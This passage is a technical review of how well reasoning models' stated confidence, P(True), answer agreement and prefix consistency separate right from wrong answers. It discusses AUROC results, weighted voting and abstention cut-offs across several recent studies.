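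Overconfidence is also a poor guide to how well scores rank answers, because AUROC measures ranking and ignores calibration. Del and colleagues cite Yoon and colleagues, Mei and colleagues, and *Thinking Out Loud* by Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) as consistent with their finding that a single stated score from a reasoning model separates right from wrong answers fairly well. On this reading, the three 2025 papers don't disagree about the facts. The reported overconfidence matters to a user who needs a literal probability, but the same scores are often good enough for deciding which answers to check first.

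### Combining stated confidence with agreement

Those three papers all used one sample per question. Del and colleagues took ten and measured how the scores improve with more samples. They tested gpt-oss-20b at its high reasoning setting, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The 17 tasks covered mathematics, science and engineering, and what they call humanities, which includes law, business and psychology.

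The model solved the question and ended its reply with one line for the answer and one for a confidence from 1 to 100. The instructions in the prompt were to treat the answer as fixed when choosing the number and to focus on how much doubt the model had expressed. Each reply could be up to 60,000 tokens long.

For $K$ samples, let $\hat{a}$ be the most frequent answer, with ties broken at random. Del and colleagues compared three scores for $\hat{a}$:

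- stated confidence, $\bar{c}$, the mean score of the samples that gave $\hat{a}$
- agreement, $n/K$, where $n$ is the number of samples that gave $\hat{a}$
- a combination, $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar{c} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\tfrac{n}{K}$.

Each question contributes only one answer and one score, so the AUROC doesn't measure how well the scores separate right from wrong answers to the same question. The table shows averages over the three models and the tasks in each group.

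| Questions | Score | 1 sample | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Stated | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| | Agreement | – | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| | Combined | – | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| Science and engineering | Stated | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| | Agreement | – | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| | Combined | – | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | Stated | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
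| | Agreement | – | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| | Combined | – | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

In every group, the combined score from two samples beats either of the other scores from eight samples. Outside mathematics, stated confidence hardly improves after five samples, and the combined score gains only about 0.02 from two samples to eight.

An example shows why the combination works. On one question, both samples give the same answer, with stated confidences of 85 and 95. On another, they give different answers, and the program randomly picks the one with a stated confidence of 98. Stated confidence alone ranks the second question higher, at 0.98 against 0.90, but the combined score ranks the first higher, at 0.95 against 0.74. With two samples, agreement raises the combined score as much as 50 points of stated confidence would. Stated scores rarely differ by that much, so in effect the program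 ranks questions first by whether the samples agree, then by stated confidence.

This may be why the exact weights hardly matter. Del and colleagues tried weights between 0 and 1 and got nearly the same AUROC as long as both parts had some weight. Disagreement is also informative because when two samples give different answers, at most one is right. A random pick between them is therefore right at most half the time, even if the model is right 90% of the time overall.

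Agreement by itself is weaker because reasoning models often repeat their mistakes. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often. With two samples, agreement takes only two values, so its AUROC is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(P(\text{agree} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{agree} \mid \text{wrong})\bigr)$$

For Qwen3-30B-A3B on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the AUROC is 0.570, so the two probabilities differ by 0.14. The model gets 95% of these problems right, so nearly all of its right answers must come from pairs of samples that agree. When it is wrong, the second sample therefore gives the same wrong answer about 85% of the time. The same calculation gives roughly two thirds for the other two models. Some of these cases may be mistakes in the answer key. Still, the result fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike, and drawing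 more samples cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time.

Stated confidence can sometimes catch these repeated errors. With eight samples on GSM8K, Qwen3-30B-A3B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.777, compared with 0.597 for agreement. The two scores also provided fairly different information when there were few samples, as their rank correlation was low. The correlation rose as samples were added, and it was lowest in mathematics, where combining the scores helped most.

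### How special is mathematics?

Del and colleagues conclude that the scores improve fastest and combine best in mathematics, which they suggest is because developers have concentrated reinforcement learning there. Part of the difference comes from AIME, which has only 60 problems but counts as much in the mathematics average as GSM8K or the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro. gpt-oss-20b solved about 96% of the AIME problems in one attempt and 98% with eight votes, so its AUROC there depends on one to three wrong answers.

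Without AIME, the gain from one stated score to the combined score with two samples shrinks from 0.129 to 0.079, not much more than the 0.064 in the other two groups. The combined score from two samples and the stated score from eight are then nearly equal (0.816 and 0.812). Even without AIME, going from two to eight samples raises the combined score by about 0.04 in mathematics, twice as much as in the other groups.

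The individual tasks are more informative than the group averages. The accuracy in this table is that of a single sample.

| Task | Accuracy | Stated, 1 sample | Combined, 2 samples | Combined, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 71% | 0.792 | 0.865 | 0.873 |
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | 93% | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.887 |
| Business | 84% | 0.792 | 0.843 | 0.861 |
| Chemistry | 87% | 0.780 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
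| Physics | 84% | 0.746 | 0.823 | 0.838 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 65% | 0.746 | 0.803 | 0.821 |
| Biology | 88% | 0.724 | 0.794 | 0.817 |
| GSM8K | 94% | 0.687 | 0.777 | 0.824 |
| Philosophy | 62% | 0.717 | 0.769 | 0.782 |
| Psychology | 74% | 0.681 | 0.755 | 0.786 |
| History | 61% | 0.636 | 0.693 | 0.716 |
| Law | 47% | 0.574 | 0.654 | 0.681 |

Difficulty alone doesn't explain the order, because engineering and psychology have similar accuracy but the scores separate right from wrong answers much better in engineering. The tasks at the top probably involve more calculation. Calculation errors are often detectable because the result matches none of the options or changes on the next attempt, while a false belief about a legal rule may produce neither sign. In law, with eight samples, stated confidence stayed at about 0.59 while agreement between samples reached 0.668, so a second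 sample is more useful there than the stated score.

The prompt affected AUROC less than the subject of the questions did. Del and colleagues tried three instructions for the confidence score, using each either in the original reply or in a separate pass where the model read the whole trace and reasoned about it again. The table shows the AUROC on some of the tasks.

| Instruction | When | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
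|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just give a number | Same reply | 0.732 | 0.772 | 0.700 |
| Check the reasoning | Same reply | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.706 |
| Consider your doubts | Same reply | 0.694 | 0.761 | 0.714 |
| Just give a number | Separate pass | 0.704 | 0.762 | 0.718 |
| Check the reasoning | Separate pass | 0.738 | 0.764 | 0.715 |
| Look for signs of doubt | Separate pass | 0.676 | 0.720 | 0.680 |

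A second round of reasoning gave no consistent advantage over having the model state its confidence at the end of the first. The second round can also use as many tokens as a second attempt at the question, and a second attempt improves the ranking more. Searching the trace for hedges and hesitation did worst in all three groups, so counts of words such as "wait" or "maybe" are a poor guide to correctness on their own.

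The main results used the third instruction, which was the weakest of the three same-reply versions in mathematics. For mathematics, they therefore slightly underestimate how well stated confidence works and slightly overestimate the gain from combining it with agreement.

### Confidence and the decision to answer

A stated score that ranks answers fairly well may still measure something other than the chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether it says more about the model's willingness to stand by its answer. The experiment had three steps, each in a separate call:

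1. The model reasoned about a question and answered it.
2. It saw the question, its answer and its trace, and chose one of ten phrases for how likely the answer was to be correct.
3. It saw the same material again and decided whether to show the answer to a user or to abstain. The prompt warned it to be careful and to abstain if no option was clearly correct.

The second step didn't mention that the model would later be able to abstain. Every answer therefore had a confidence score and two outcomes, namely whether it was right and whether the model stood by it. Kumaran calculated the AUROC of the same score for both outcomes and subtracted:

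$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The reasoning models were Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-235B with reasoning on, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Each answered four sets of questions: a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, science questions from MMLU-Pro, hard questions from SuperGPQA, and Humanity's Last Exam, which is very difficult and has no answer options. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, confidence predicted the decision better than correctness. The median difference was 0.16, about the same as in four models without reasoning.

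A positive difference doesn't show that the score reflects anything besides the model's estimate of correctness. Suppose the score is only an imperfect estimate of the chance of being right, and the model abstains whenever the score is below 0.5. The score then predicts the decision to abstain perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness less well, so the difference is positive.

To rule this out, Kumaran needed a second measure of how much evidence the model had for its answer. For the non-reasoning models, this was the token probability of the chosen option, rescaled on separate questions. Kumaran used linear regression to remove the part of the stated score that the token probability could predict. If the stated score were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should predict neither the decision nor correctness. It predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but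 not correctness (0.49). This is good evidence that part of stated confidence relates to the decision and not to correctness.

Tests on the internal activations of Gemma 4, with reasoning off, support the same conclusion. Using activations from just after the model answered, before it was told it could abstain, a simple classifier predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. A similar classifier for whether the answer was correct reached about 0.66. Shifting the activations in the direction associated with low stated confidence, with the part shared with token probability removed, made the model abstain more often.

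The separation is less secure for reasoning models. By the end of a long trace, the model has usually settled on an answer, and the probability of the chosen option is close to 1 whether or not it is right. So Kumaran cut the trace at 95% of its length, asked for an answer there and read the probabilities of the options. On the hard SuperGPQA questions, these probabilities gave an AUROC of about 0.52, and those at the end of the trace gave only 0.58. Adjusting the stated score for such a weak measure changes it very little. Kumaran also removed the part of the score that could be predicted from whether the answer was right, but an honest estimate of the odds would still vary among right answers and could still predict the decision. The stated scores kept a median of 87% of their power to predict the decision, which is to be expected under either explanation.

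The same problem affects the direct comparison between stated confidence and token probability. Token probabilities were available for seven combinations of reasoning model and question set. In four of them, stated confidence was better than token probability at ranking right answers above wrong ones. In non-reasoning models, token probability usually did better. The change is probably due more to worse token probabilities than to better stated confidence, and Kumaran treats the probabilities from reasoning models as only a partial reference.

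A cut-off on the stated score will tend to withhold the same answers that the model would have withheld if asked. The models' own decisions to abstain had some value, since all four abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones in every set of questions, by 5 to 26 percentage points. But if a model wouldn't withhold a wrong answer, its stated score for that answer is likely to be high. Agreement between samples is a useful complement because it doesn't depend on how the model rates its answer, although it fails when the model repeats the same error.

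### A P(True) result below chance

Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) got a much worse result with P(True) in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*. They were looking for a signal to improve voting, and tested P(True) on all 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions with Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that can run with or without reasoning. The model produced 128 chains of thought per question at a temperature of 1.5. The researchers divided these into 16 groups of eight and took the most frequent answer in each group, giving 192,512 answers.

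| Score | AUROC | Accuracy of the top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement within the group | 0.705 | 58.8% |
| P(True), mean of eight samples | 0.614 | 51.4% |
| P(True), raw | 0.472 | 32.1% |

The groups were right 35.4% of the time overall. Keeping only the quarter with the highest raw P(True) would have given slightly worse answers than choosing at random.

There are too many rows for the result to be bad luck, but a problem with the set-up could still explain it. The paper doesn't state whether reasoning was on, so this may not be a result about a reasoning model. It doesn't give the P(True) prompt either. Averaging over eight samples raised the AUROC to 0.614, which is another reason for doubt. If a high P(True) really were a sign of a wrong answer, averaging should normally push the AUROC further below 0.5. One possible explanation is that the raw score came from a single sample whose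 own answer differed from its group's, but the paper doesn't define the raw score precisely enough to tell.

Sakai and colleagues think the result is specific to this model and setting, because a small model at a high temperature produces wrong answers that sound confident and then rates them as correct. The setting seems to matter more than the model, since Wang and Stengel-Eskin got an AUROC of 0.72 from P(True) with the same Qwen3-1.7B on short trivia questions. Sakai and colleagues also used a temperature far above the 0.6 that Del and colleagues used for a larger Qwen3 model on its developers' advice.

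Sakai and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning may have damaged the model's confidence, but this is less convincing. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the smaller models learned from the outputs of larger ones. Also, gpt-oss-20b, which did go through reinforcement learning, still gave useful stated scores in tests by Del and colleagues.

The result therefore doesn't prove that P(True) fails on reasoning models. But GPT-OSS-120B's P(True) was also no better than chance in tests by Kapikiran and colleagues, again with an unknown reasoning setting. There is much better evidence for stated scores, so they are safer to use unless a user has checked P(True) on the exact model and prompt.

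### Abstaining and routing in practice

A sensible starting point for a reasoning model is to draw two samples, ask for a confidence score at the end of each, and average the stated confidence with the agreement between the two answers. This takes about twice as much compute as a single answer. If that is too much for every question, one sample's stated score still gives some information, at least in subjects that involve calculation.

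How much the ranking helps depends on its AUROC. Suppose a model gets 80% of its questions right, and the user withholds the 20% of answers with the lowest scores. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.85, typical of the combined score in engineering or mathematics, raises accuracy on the remaining answers to about 90%. An AUROC of 0.65, typical in law, raises it only to about 83%. The law questions were also much harder. Del and colleagues measured 47% accuracy on them, and withholding the lower-scoring half of the answers would raise accuracy on the rest only to about 58%.

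The user should set the cut-off using labelled questions of the same kind. A rule such as "accept everything above 90%" relies on stated confidence matching accuracy, and on hard factual questions reasoning models have stated far more confidence than their accuracy justified. The cut-off may also need to differ by subject. Del and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for each task, so their figures don't show how well one cut-off would work on a mixture of law and mathematics. If a model states about 90% in both, a single cut-off would let through many more wrong answers in law.

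A low score suggests that the model's answer is probably wrong, but not that a stronger model would get it right. Before paying to route low-scoring questions to a stronger model, the user can check on a few hundred labelled questions how often that model corrects the low-scoring answers. If both models tend to fail on the same questions, routing adds cost without much gain, and it is better to send those questions to a person or check the answers against a reliable reference.

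Neither use protects against an error that the model repeats with confidence. If the model gives the same wrong answer in two samples, with 95% confidence each time, the combined score is 0.975, near the top of any ranking. Where such an error would be serious, the user should also check a random selection of high-scoring answers, because checking only low-scoring ones will miss these errors.

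## Reasoning models: ranking answers to the same question

A weighted vote can beat a plain one only if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong answers to the same question. Iwase and colleagues tested this on five reasoning models: GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI, Nemotron 3 30B and Nemotron 2 9B from Nvidia, and Ministral 3 14B from Mistral. On average, P(True) and the stated score did only slightly better than guessing, but P(True) varied a lot between models.

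The models answered 193 problems from four benchmarks. FrontierScience-Olympiad has 100 olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology. The other three are mathematics competitions: HMMT February 2026 (33 problems), AIME 2025 (30) and Brumo 2025 (30). None of the problems is multiple-choice, so a model can't reveal a failed calculation by picking the nearest option.

Iwase and colleagues sampled 128 traces per problem, or 64 for Ministral. Average trace length ranged from 3,300 tokens (GPT-OSS-120B on science) to 39,800 (Nemotron 30B on HMMT). Single-sample accuracy ranged from 9% (Ministral on science) to 90% (Nemotron 30B on AIME). They calculated the AUROC separately for each problem that had both right and wrong samples, then averaged over those problems.

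### P(True) and stated scores on five models

| Model | Score | Science | HMMT | AIME | Brumo | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | P(True) | 0.568 | 0.550 | 0.551 | 0.527 | 0.55 |
| | Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.516 | 0.552 | 0.505 | 0.436 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | P(True) | 0.587 | 0.667 | 0.592 | 0.583 | 0.61 |
| | Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.516 | 0.574 | 0.561 | 0.511 | 0.54 |
| Nemotron 30B | P(True) | 0.493 | 0.532 | 0.578 | 0.564 | 0.54 |
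| | Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.524 | 0.489 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 0.54 |
| Nemotron 9B | P(True) | 0.620 | 0.635 | 0.724 | 0.708 | 0.67 |
| | Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.571 | 0.563 | 0.584 | 0.548 | 0.57 |
| Ministral 14B | P(True) | 0.469 | 0.454 | 0.441 | 0.477 | 0.46 |
| | Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.505 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.450 | 0.50 |

Across all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, P(True) averages 0.57 and the stated score averages 0.53. P(True) is higher in 14 of the 20.

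How well P(True) ranks answers depends much more on the model than on the benchmark. P(True) is above 0.6 on every benchmark for Nemotron 9B and below 0.5 on every benchmark for Ministral. Averaged over models, it ranges only from 0.55 on science to 0.58 on AIME. Stronger models don't have better confidence scores. Nemotron 9B is the smallest of the five models, and both GPT-OSS models and Nemotron 30B solve more problems than it does on every benchmark.

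Individual values in the table are imprecise because few problems have both right and wrong samples (47 to 80 for each science value and 17 to 26 for each mathematics value). Iwase and colleagues give no margins of error. If the AUROC of individual problems has a standard deviation of 0.2, which seems plausible, an average over 20 problems has a standard error of about 0.045, so a difference such as 0.53 against 0.58 means very little.

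With its four benchmarks pooled, Nemotron 9B has 125 usable problems and an average AUROC of 0.66, about nine standard errors above 0.5 on the same assumption. Ministral has 119 problems and an average of 0.46, about two standard errors below 0.5. So P(True) clearly contains information about which of Nemotron 9B's answers are right. On Ministral it is useless for ranking answers, but the evidence that it is worse than guessing is weaker.

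### How the scores were read

Taubenfeld and colleagues forced their models to write a 0 or 1 as the next token after the scoring prompt. Iwase and colleagues put the same prompt after the finished trace but let the model write any amount of text before the digit. They did this because a reasoning model may insert control tokens or more reasoning first.

The models differed widely in how much they wrote before giving the digit. Nemotron 9B wrote only 3 to 5 tokens on average, Nemotron 30B 100 to 270, and the GPT-OSS models about 180 to 390. Ministral wrote 1,300 to 1,800, which is enough for a second round of reasoning. P(True) worked best for Nemotron 9B, which wrote the least, and worst for Ministral, which wrote the most. Five models are too few to show that the amount of writing caused the difference, but the pattern fits the concern that a probability read after new reasoning mostly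 reflects how that reasoning ended.

The program may also have read some probabilities at the wrong position. It looked for the end of any reasoning and took the next position where "0" or "1" was among the 20 most probable tokens. A digit can be on that list with a tiny probability while the model is writing something else. Dividing by the sum of the two digits' probabilities then hides how small they were.

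Comparing P(True) with the written digit from the same reply gives a rough check on whether the program read the probability at the place where the model wrote its verdict. If it always did, P(True) should have done at least as well as the digit. On Nemotron 9B, P(True) reaches an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.72 across the four benchmarks, while the digit stays at about 0.50, presumably because the model nearly always writes the same one. On GPT-OSS-120B, however, the digit did better than P(True) on all three mathematics benchmarks (for example 0.59 against 0.55 on HMMT), and on Ministral it did slightly better on all four benchmarks. The differences are small, but they suggest that reading the probability at the verdict more reliably could improve P(True) on some of these models.

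It probably wouldn't help with Ministral. Iwase and colleagues also tested self-certainty and DeepConf tail, two scores that are computed from the trace's token probabilities and need no scoring prompt. On Ministral, their AUROCs were between 0.32 and 0.42 on every benchmark, so the token probabilities seem to show more certainty in wrong traces than in right ones.

The program that extracted stated scores looked for a number before the first closing bracket, so it missed the 70 in a reply such as "score) 70". It found no score in 19% to 56% of replies from the GPT-OSS models and Nemotron 30B, and the AUROCs exclude these replies. But missing scores don't explain the weak results, because Nemotron 9B and Ministral were missing almost none. Their stated scores had an average AUROC of 0.53, the same as for the other three models.

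### How this compares with instruction-tuned models

On the nine instruction-tuned models of Taubenfeld and colleagues, WQD was 62.3% for P(True) and 56.1% for the stated score. The corresponding averages here, 0.57 and 0.53, are lower, but the comparison is loose for several reasons:

- WQD gives evenly split questions more weight, while the averages here count every problem equally.
- The problems here are harder than those in GSM8K, MATH and the other two datasets of the CISC study.
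- The models differ in family, size and training, and the scoring prompt no longer forces an immediate digit.

The drop may be larger in mathematics than the averages suggest. The instruction-tuned models had their best values in mathematics, with 68% on GSM8K and 64% on MATH. P(True) averages 57% across the 15 mathematics results for the reasoning models.

Difficulty alone could produce some of this drop. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on hard science problems, measuring confidence from the token probabilities of the answer. Confidence was related to correctness across problems, but among answers to the same problem the estimated relation was slightly negative, with an interval that included zero. Weak ranking within hard problems is therefore not limited to long reasoning. The paper left open whether reasoning models behave the same way, because the hosted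 models could not be measured with a small token budget.

Iwase and colleagues argue that confidence scores fail particularly on difficult problems, where a vote would benefit most from them. Their P(True) results support this only in part. The science problems are the hardest for every model, and P(True) performed worst on them with Nemotron 30B and Nemotron 9B but best on them with GPT-OSS-120B. They illustrate the claim with a plot of GPT-OSS-120B's average P(True) for right and wrong traces on each of 73 science problems, in which the two groups largely overlap. But the plot mixes problems, so the groups can overlap even if right traces score slightly higher than wrong ones on every problem.

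A stated score that does well across questions can still be poor at ranking answers to the same question. Del and colleagues found that a single stated score had an AUROC of about 0.7 across questions, while Iwase and colleagues found 0.53 within a question. Both studies tested GPT-OSS-20B, but Del and colleagues used its high reasoning setting and Iwase and colleagues the medium one. The two groups also asked for the score in different ways, so not all of the gap comes from the type of comparison.

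### Rewriting the end of a trace

Iwase and colleagues propose a rival score, prefix consistency, which doesn't ask the model to judge its answers. They cut each finished trace after 75% of its tokens and have the model write the rest again. The original answer scores 1 if the model reaches it again and ½ if it doesn't, because it then appears in only one of the two versions.

Right answers return more often. On the science problems, GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 66% of its right answers and 22% of its wrong ones. With $r_C$ and $r_W$ for these two rates, the AUROC is

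$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + r_C - r_W}{2} = \frac{1 + 0.660 - 0.223}{2} = 0.72$$

On the same problems, Nemotron 9B reproduced 45% of its right answers and 37.5% of its wrong ones, so prefix consistency scores only 0.54 there. Over all 20 combinations, prefix consistency ranges from 0.54 to 0.80 and averages 0.69. It scored highest in 15 combinations, P(True) in three, all on Nemotron 9B, and DeepConf tail in two, both on GPT-OSS-120B.

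Iwase and colleagues don't claim to know why right answers recur more often. In one wrong trace they show, the rewritten ending follows the same faulty reasoning but reaches a different wrong answer.

These AUROCs make prefix consistency look more useful for voting than it is, because part of the score is ordinary agreement between samples. Suppose the model gives the right answer to a problem 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. If the program discarded the whole trace and started again, a right answer would return 60% of the time and a wrong one 40%. The AUROC would be 0.60, even though the second attempt is only another ordinary vote. Keeping 75% of the trace adds information about that trace, but how often an answer returns still partly reflects how common it is. Agreement between samples does not raise the AUROC of P(True) in this way.

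The results by difficulty fit this explanation. In all five models, right answers returned more often on problems that the model usually solves, while the return rate of wrong answers depended much less on difficulty. The score is therefore most informative on easier problems, where a plain vote is already likely to be right. However, right answers still returned more often than wrong ones on problems that the model solves less than half the time, so using the score can sometimes select a right answer that would lose a plain vote.

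Prefix consistency uses more tokens than P(True). On four of the models, regenerating the endings added 25% to 34% to the number of generated tokens, and on Ministral it added 49% to 60%. P(True) added fewer than 10 tokens per trace on Nemotron 9B and about 17% to 21% to the total on Ministral, which reasoned again before its verdict.

The method also requires the full trace and a way to make the model continue from the middle of it. Many closed models hide the trace or show only a summary, so users can't apply the method to them. Unlike P(True), it doesn't need log-probabilities.

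Iwase and colleagues don't appear to have chosen the 75% cut to favour their own method. They used it throughout, and on GPT-OSS-20B earlier cuts gave higher AUROCs on all three mathematics benchmarks (for example, 0.78 instead of 0.73 on AIME with a cut at 25%), although they used more tokens. The bigger worry is how well the competing scores were read and weighted.

### Voting with equal numbers of tokens

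To compare voting methods fairly, Iwase and colleagues gave each one the same token budget and let it use as many samples as fit within that budget. They used the raw confidence scores as weights, with no softmax or tuning of $T$. They feared that searching for $T$ would overfit such small benchmarks, and a softmax with $T$ fixed at 1 did consistently worse than raw scores. The comparison therefore tests a weaker form of CISC, although omitting the softmax and the tuning doesn't affect the AUROCs.

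Prefix consistency had sharper weights. The table uses the variant in which an answer that appears in both versions counts four times as much as one that appears in only one. It shows accuracy in per cent with 5 million tokens per problem.

| Model | Benchmark | Plain vote | P(True) | Stated, 0 to 100 | Prefix consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 49.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.3 |
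| | HMMT | 76.3 | 78.4 | 76.6 | 78.2 |
| | AIME | 90.0 | 90.6 | 90.2 | 93.0 |
| | Brumo | 83.3 | 84.4 | 82.7 | 84.2 |
| Nemotron 30B | Science | 49.0 | 49.2 | 49.7 | 50.4 |
| | HMMT | 80.2 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 80.3 |
| | AIME | 96.7 | 96.7 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| | Brumo | 93.1 | 92.9 | 91.6 | 96.8 |
| Ministral 14B | Science | 14.2 | 14.6 | 13.6 | 17.3 |
| | HMMT | 45.8 | 43.3 | 43.0 | 44.7 |
| | AIME | 56.9 | 54.2 | 56.8 | 61.6 |
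| | Brumo | 69.9 | 66.1 | 67.2 | 74.0 |

P(True) helped GPT-OSS-120B a little, made almost no difference to Nemotron 30B and lowered Ministral's accuracy on all three mathematics benchmarks, in line with its AUROCs. It also helped in two cases where its AUROC was relatively high. With 250,000 tokens, it raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on HMMT from 73.6% to 75.0%, and Nemotron 9B's on Brumo from 73.7% to 74.5%, the best result of any method there.

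The gains on GPT-OSS-120B appeared mainly with very large votes. Five million tokens cover about 700 of its HMMT traces, which the program drew with replacement from the stored 128. With 250,000 tokens, or about 36 traces, the P(True) vote scored 70.6% and the plain vote 70.8%. On all four benchmarks, the P(True) vote needed 7% to 20% more tokens than the plain vote to reach 90% of the plain vote's eventual improvement over a single sample. On instruction-tuned models, the P(True) vote needed fewer tokens than the plain vote.

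Stated scores gave no overall benefit. With 1 million tokens, they raised accuracy in 10 of the 20 combinations and lowered it in the other 10, and the average change was −0.2 percentage points. They also didn't help at the small sample sizes CISC was designed for. For Nemotron 30B, 250,000 tokens cover only 6 to 11 traces, and weighting by stated scores lowered its accuracy on all four benchmarks, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Part of the damage may come from the missing scores, which the program replaced with 50 for voting. A sample with an unreadable reply therefore counted about half as much as one with a stated score of 95.

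The written 0-or-1 score, which helped the instruction-tuned models least, had some of the largest effects on the reasoning models. With 1 million tokens, it raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on HMMT from 74.5% to 77.7% and GPT-OSS-20B's on Brumo from 92.2% to 95.1%, but it lowered Ministral's on Brumo from 69.1% to 61.6%. A raw weight of 0 removes a sample from the vote, so this score changes the result more often than one that gives every sample a similar weight.

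All of these differences are small when counted in problems. One HMMT problem counts for 3 percentage points, so P(True)'s gain of 2.1 points for GPT-OSS-120B is less than one problem. Ministral's loss of 3.8 points on Brumo is about one problem. The published margins of error, a few tenths of a point, cover only the random draws from the stored traces, not how much the results would change with other problems. Decisive cases were also rare in Althoubi's larger comparison, where weighted and plain voting agreed on 98.5% of the pairs of problem and method. The weighted vote was right in 56.3% of the rest.

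The evidence for prefix consistency is stronger, but in mathematics it also comes from few problems. The 3-point gain for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME is about one problem out of 30. On the science problems, where there is more data, prefix consistency gained 3.1 points for Ministral but only 0.4 for GPT-OSS-120B, even though its AUROC for GPT-OSS-120B was 0.72.

Iwase and colleagues emphasise that prefix consistency matched a plain vote's final accuracy with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens, and up to 21 times fewer. They counted accuracy as matched at 99% of the improvement from a single sample to a very large plain vote. As with CISC, the savings look large partly because big plain votes improve so slowly. The factor of 21 comes from GPT-OSS-120B on science questions. When the target there was 90% of the improvement, prefix consistency needed about half as many tokens as the plain vote, which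 is still a useful saving.

P(True) is worth testing as a way to weight a reasoning model's votes, because it takes little compute and worked well on Nemotron 9B. If the AUROC of individual problems again has a standard deviation of 0.2, a test needs about 33 problems with both right and wrong samples to put a true average of 0.57 two standard errors above 0.5. If the measured average is close to 0.5, a plain vote is safer.

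## The same model with reasoning on and off

P(True) was worse at ranking answers to the same question in the five reasoning models than in the nine instruction-tuned ones. Reasoning may not be the cause, because the two groups also differ in other ways. Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off is a cleaner test. Kumaran did this with Qwen3-235B but collected only one answer per question, so the results can't show how reasoning affects voting among several answers.

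Althoubi used the same switch and had Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B each answer 1,171 problems eight times with reasoning on and eight times with it off, keeping the weights, prompt and sampling settings the same. Three of the five benchmarks, MATH-500 (500 problems), AIME (90) and AMC (83, from another school competition), contain mathematics problems without answer options. The other two are multiple-choice, with 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond (four options each) and 300 questions from MMLU-Pro (ten options each). Althoubi also tested two Olmo 3 Think models, which reason, and two instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models on the same problems to check whether a pattern is specific to Qwen3.

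Reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 19% to 72% on AIME and from 50% to 63% on GPQA Diamond, while using about four times as many tokens. These results come from a single-author preprint that used one random seed, so they need independent confirmation.

### The collision index

The collision index is the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical. If a problem has $n$ wrong samples, of which $n_a$ give the wrong answer $a$, the index is

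$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose a model answers the cafeteria question eight times. Three answers are correct, 9, and the other five are 27, 27, 27, 49 and 3. The five wrong answers form ten pairs, three of which match, so the index is 0.3. The formula gives the same result, (3 × 2) / (5 × 4).

Althoubi averaged the index over all problems with at least two wrong answers. The last column repeats the comparison on matched problems, where the model gave at least two wrong answers in each mode.

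| Benchmark | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Increase | Increase, matched problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.130 | 0.084 |
| | 32B | 0.297 | 0.487 | 0.190 | 0.156 |
| AIME | 8B | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.122 | 0.134 |
| | 32B | 0.096 | 0.193 | 0.097 | 0.095 |
| AMC | 8B | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.035 | 0.135 |
| | 32B | 0.163 | 0.594 | 0.431 | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 8B | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.121 | 0.129 |
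| | 32B | 0.609 | 0.744 | 0.135 | 0.097 |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.147 | 0.124 |
| | 32B | 0.590 | 0.771 | 0.181 | 0.088 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and the index were equally likely to rise or fall in each, this would happen one time in 1,024. They aren't independent, since they involve only two models from one family, so Althoubi puts more weight on the simpler fact that the index rose for both models on every benchmark.

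The matched comparison matters because reasoning leaves far fewer problems with two or more wrong answers. Those that remain are probably harder, and hard problems might lead to repeated errors in either mode. On matched problems, the index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough data, by a median of 0.124, compared with 0.133 without matching. Althoubi dropped the comparison for Qwen3-32B on AMC because only seven problems qualified. Only three of the nine intervals exclude zero, all on multiple-choice questions, where the most problems matched.

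Faulty answer keys could account for part of the increase. If a key is wrong, a better model will give the true answer more consistently, and the grader will count it as a repeated error. MATH-500 has only about 20 matched problems, so a few wrong keys would affect the result.

Even with reasoning off, wrong answers coincided about 60% of the time on both benchmarks. If they had been spread evenly over the wrong options, they would have coincided a third of the time on a four-option question and a ninth of the time on a ten-option question. Reasoning therefore strengthens a tendency that the models already had.

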